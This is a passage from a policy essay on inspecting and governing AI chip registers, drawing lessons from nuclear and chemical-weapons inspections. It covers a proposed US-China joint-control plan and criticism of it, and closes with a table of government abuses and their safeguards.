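Countries keep their own accounts of nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those accounts against their own counts, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. An international chip inspectorate could work the same way, checking national registers for missing chips without holding a searchable list of every customer.

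Nuclear inspections can also limit what inspectors learn. Sastry and colleagues mention "information barriers", which show inspectors enough about a warhead to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, and hide the rest. Confidential computing could do the same for a training run.

The most useful American model is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. Congress worried about warrantless searches and stolen trade secrets, so the Act addresses both. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. For a "challenge" inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so that rule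 is untested.

The Act also lets a company sue the US government if an international inspector reveals its confidential business information, and generally prevents the public release of what inspectors learn. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but the Act bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining. Otherwise, a treaty visit could have become a way to look for pollution or safety violations without the usual legal steps.

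A chip law could copy this almost exactly. Immigration, tax and leak investigators would have to stay out of the Ohio data centre during a treaty inspection, and BIS would need a warrant if the owner objected. BIS already helps escort international inspectors through American chemical plants. The arrangement would protect the company better than its tenants, because the Act gives the plant's owner the right to refuse an inspection.

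Both systems let governments protect their own secrets. The chemical law lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility if he decides that the inspection might threaten national security. The United States, as a recognised nuclear power, can keep IAEA inspectors away from sites it considers sensitive. If a chip treaty had the same exception, a president could use it to hide the government's own clusters, which is the one abuse that foreign inspectors would otherwise be good at finding.

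Inspection can also end abruptly. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. And inspectors may serve a national government instead of the body that sent them. In 1999 unnamed American officials told reporters that the United States had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own spying.

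### Joint control by the United States and China

Plan A would go beyond inspection. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers and would put all chips, old and new, in secure data centres that both countries audit. The paper describes this as tightening existing arrangements.

Joint audits would make it difficult for Washington to alter the register secretly, because Chinese auditors would have their own records. The audits would check whether any unlicensed customer received chips, but not whether BIS treated American applicants fairly.

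In the essay on *AI 2040*, 1a3orn raises the separate problem of how the two governments would settle disputes before they resorted to destroying each other's chips. The plan describes countries banning any training method "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". 1a3orn replies that this is simply exercising power with better information. Agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties may bargain over, as the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was meant to do for trade.

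1a3orn doubts that the gap is accidental, because two members cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote and neither government would give a third country the deciding vote. Any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. But without a procedure, each government would put its economy at a rival's mercy and could resolve disagreements only through threats, which 1a3orn compares to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis."

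The Plan A author who replied still thought the team's loose structure was best. The author believed that published research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present, even if countries had to "muddle through" each dispute.

1a3orn responded that the lack of structure would stop countries from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could wreck the economy. The paper's reply doesn't resolve this objection, because the plan can improve on the present only if both governments adopt it.

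The WTO is a less encouraging example than 1a3orn suggests. The United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which in December 2019 was left with too few members to hear cases. A written procedure between powerful countries also needs a way to keep working when one of them stops cooperating.

A partial answer would be to add smaller steps between a complaint and a shutdown. A joint technical panel could have 30 days to report on a disputed training method, during which both countries would suspend it. If the panel split, the complaining country could demand extra inspections, and then a pause at the data centre concerned, before it could act against any other site or activity. Neither side would have to accept a third country's verdict. These steps wouldn't stop a government determined to break the agreement, but they would give both leaders alternatives to threats. Publishing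 the panel's reasons would also help an affected company challenge its own government's order in court.

Third countries might also restrain the two superpowers. Friedman notes that the plan would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, within reach of the other side, and objects that it treats those countries as convenient locations. He expects host governments to bargain for access to technology, security guarantees and exemptions. If a shutdown also required the host's consent, the host's independence could help check the superpowers, although a host could sell its consent.

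### Whom do foreign inspectors protect?

International oversight mostly protects other states. Chemical inspectors look for weapons and nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but neither group is responsible for checking whether a government treats a plant's owner fairly. The EU's overseer at the US Treasury has a stronger role, but the EU negotiated that role to protect Europeans' payment records from the US government, and Americans can't rely on it against their own officials.

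Some international bodies do protect people from their own governments and, unlike inspectorates, allow individuals to bring complaints. In 2021, in a case brought by journalists and campaigners, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy and had not adequately protected journalists' confidential material. Britain had agreed to accept the court's judgments, but the United States and China have not.

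A chip agreement could borrow part of this idea by letting an owner or customer complain to the joint inspectorate that officials had used treaty data for another purpose, and by requiring the inspectorate to publish its answer. China would probably resist giving its citizens that right, and the US government might welcome a reason to drop it. A more realistic measure is to publish how often inspectors visited each site and which government requested each visit. The Ohio company could then compare its inspection record with its competitors' without depending on a sympathetic Chinese inspector.

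| Abuse | Limit | Who could remove the limit | Evidence that it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using records for a new purpose | Purpose fixed in statute | Congress | Mixed. The FBI reports that its crime-only searches now stay within the exceptions, but Congress opened census records in 1942 |
| Enforcers searching at will | Separate record-keeper | The president, by replacing its head | Weak. The tax agency gave immigration officers addresses illegally |
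| Exposing a critic's cloud provider or customers | Warrant | Congress, or judges who read exceptions broadly | Utah adopted one for prescription records; Congress has repeatedly refused one for Section 702 |
| Secret searches | Access log and outside audit | Officials who neglect to read the log | FBI searches fell 94 per cent in three years, though nobody can tell from that how many were improper |
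| Repeated inspections of an opponent | Inspector general | The president | Weak since the dismissals of 2025 |
| Keeping data illegally | Audit by the GAO | Congress | Good in one case. The gun-tracing agency deleted the records |
| Abusive treatment that victims can't prove | Published statistics | Congress, or officials who change what they count | Section 702 figures appear every year, but their method hides repeated searches |
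| Abusive shutdown | Court approval in advance | Congress, by widening the emergency exception | Untested for chips. The surveillance court made agencies rewrite their rules in 2025 |
| Gradual expansion of powers | Expiry date | Congress, by renewing the law unchanged | Produced reforms in 2024 but only short extensions in April 2026 |
| Hiding the government's own chips | Registration of those chips and foreign inspection | The president, through a security exemption or by leaving the treaty | Mixed. Nuclear inspections have lasted for decades, but North Korea expelled its inspectors |
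| Demanding a private registrar's records | Custody in another country | The host government | Partial. The US Treasury had to accept European checks after SWIFT moved its data |
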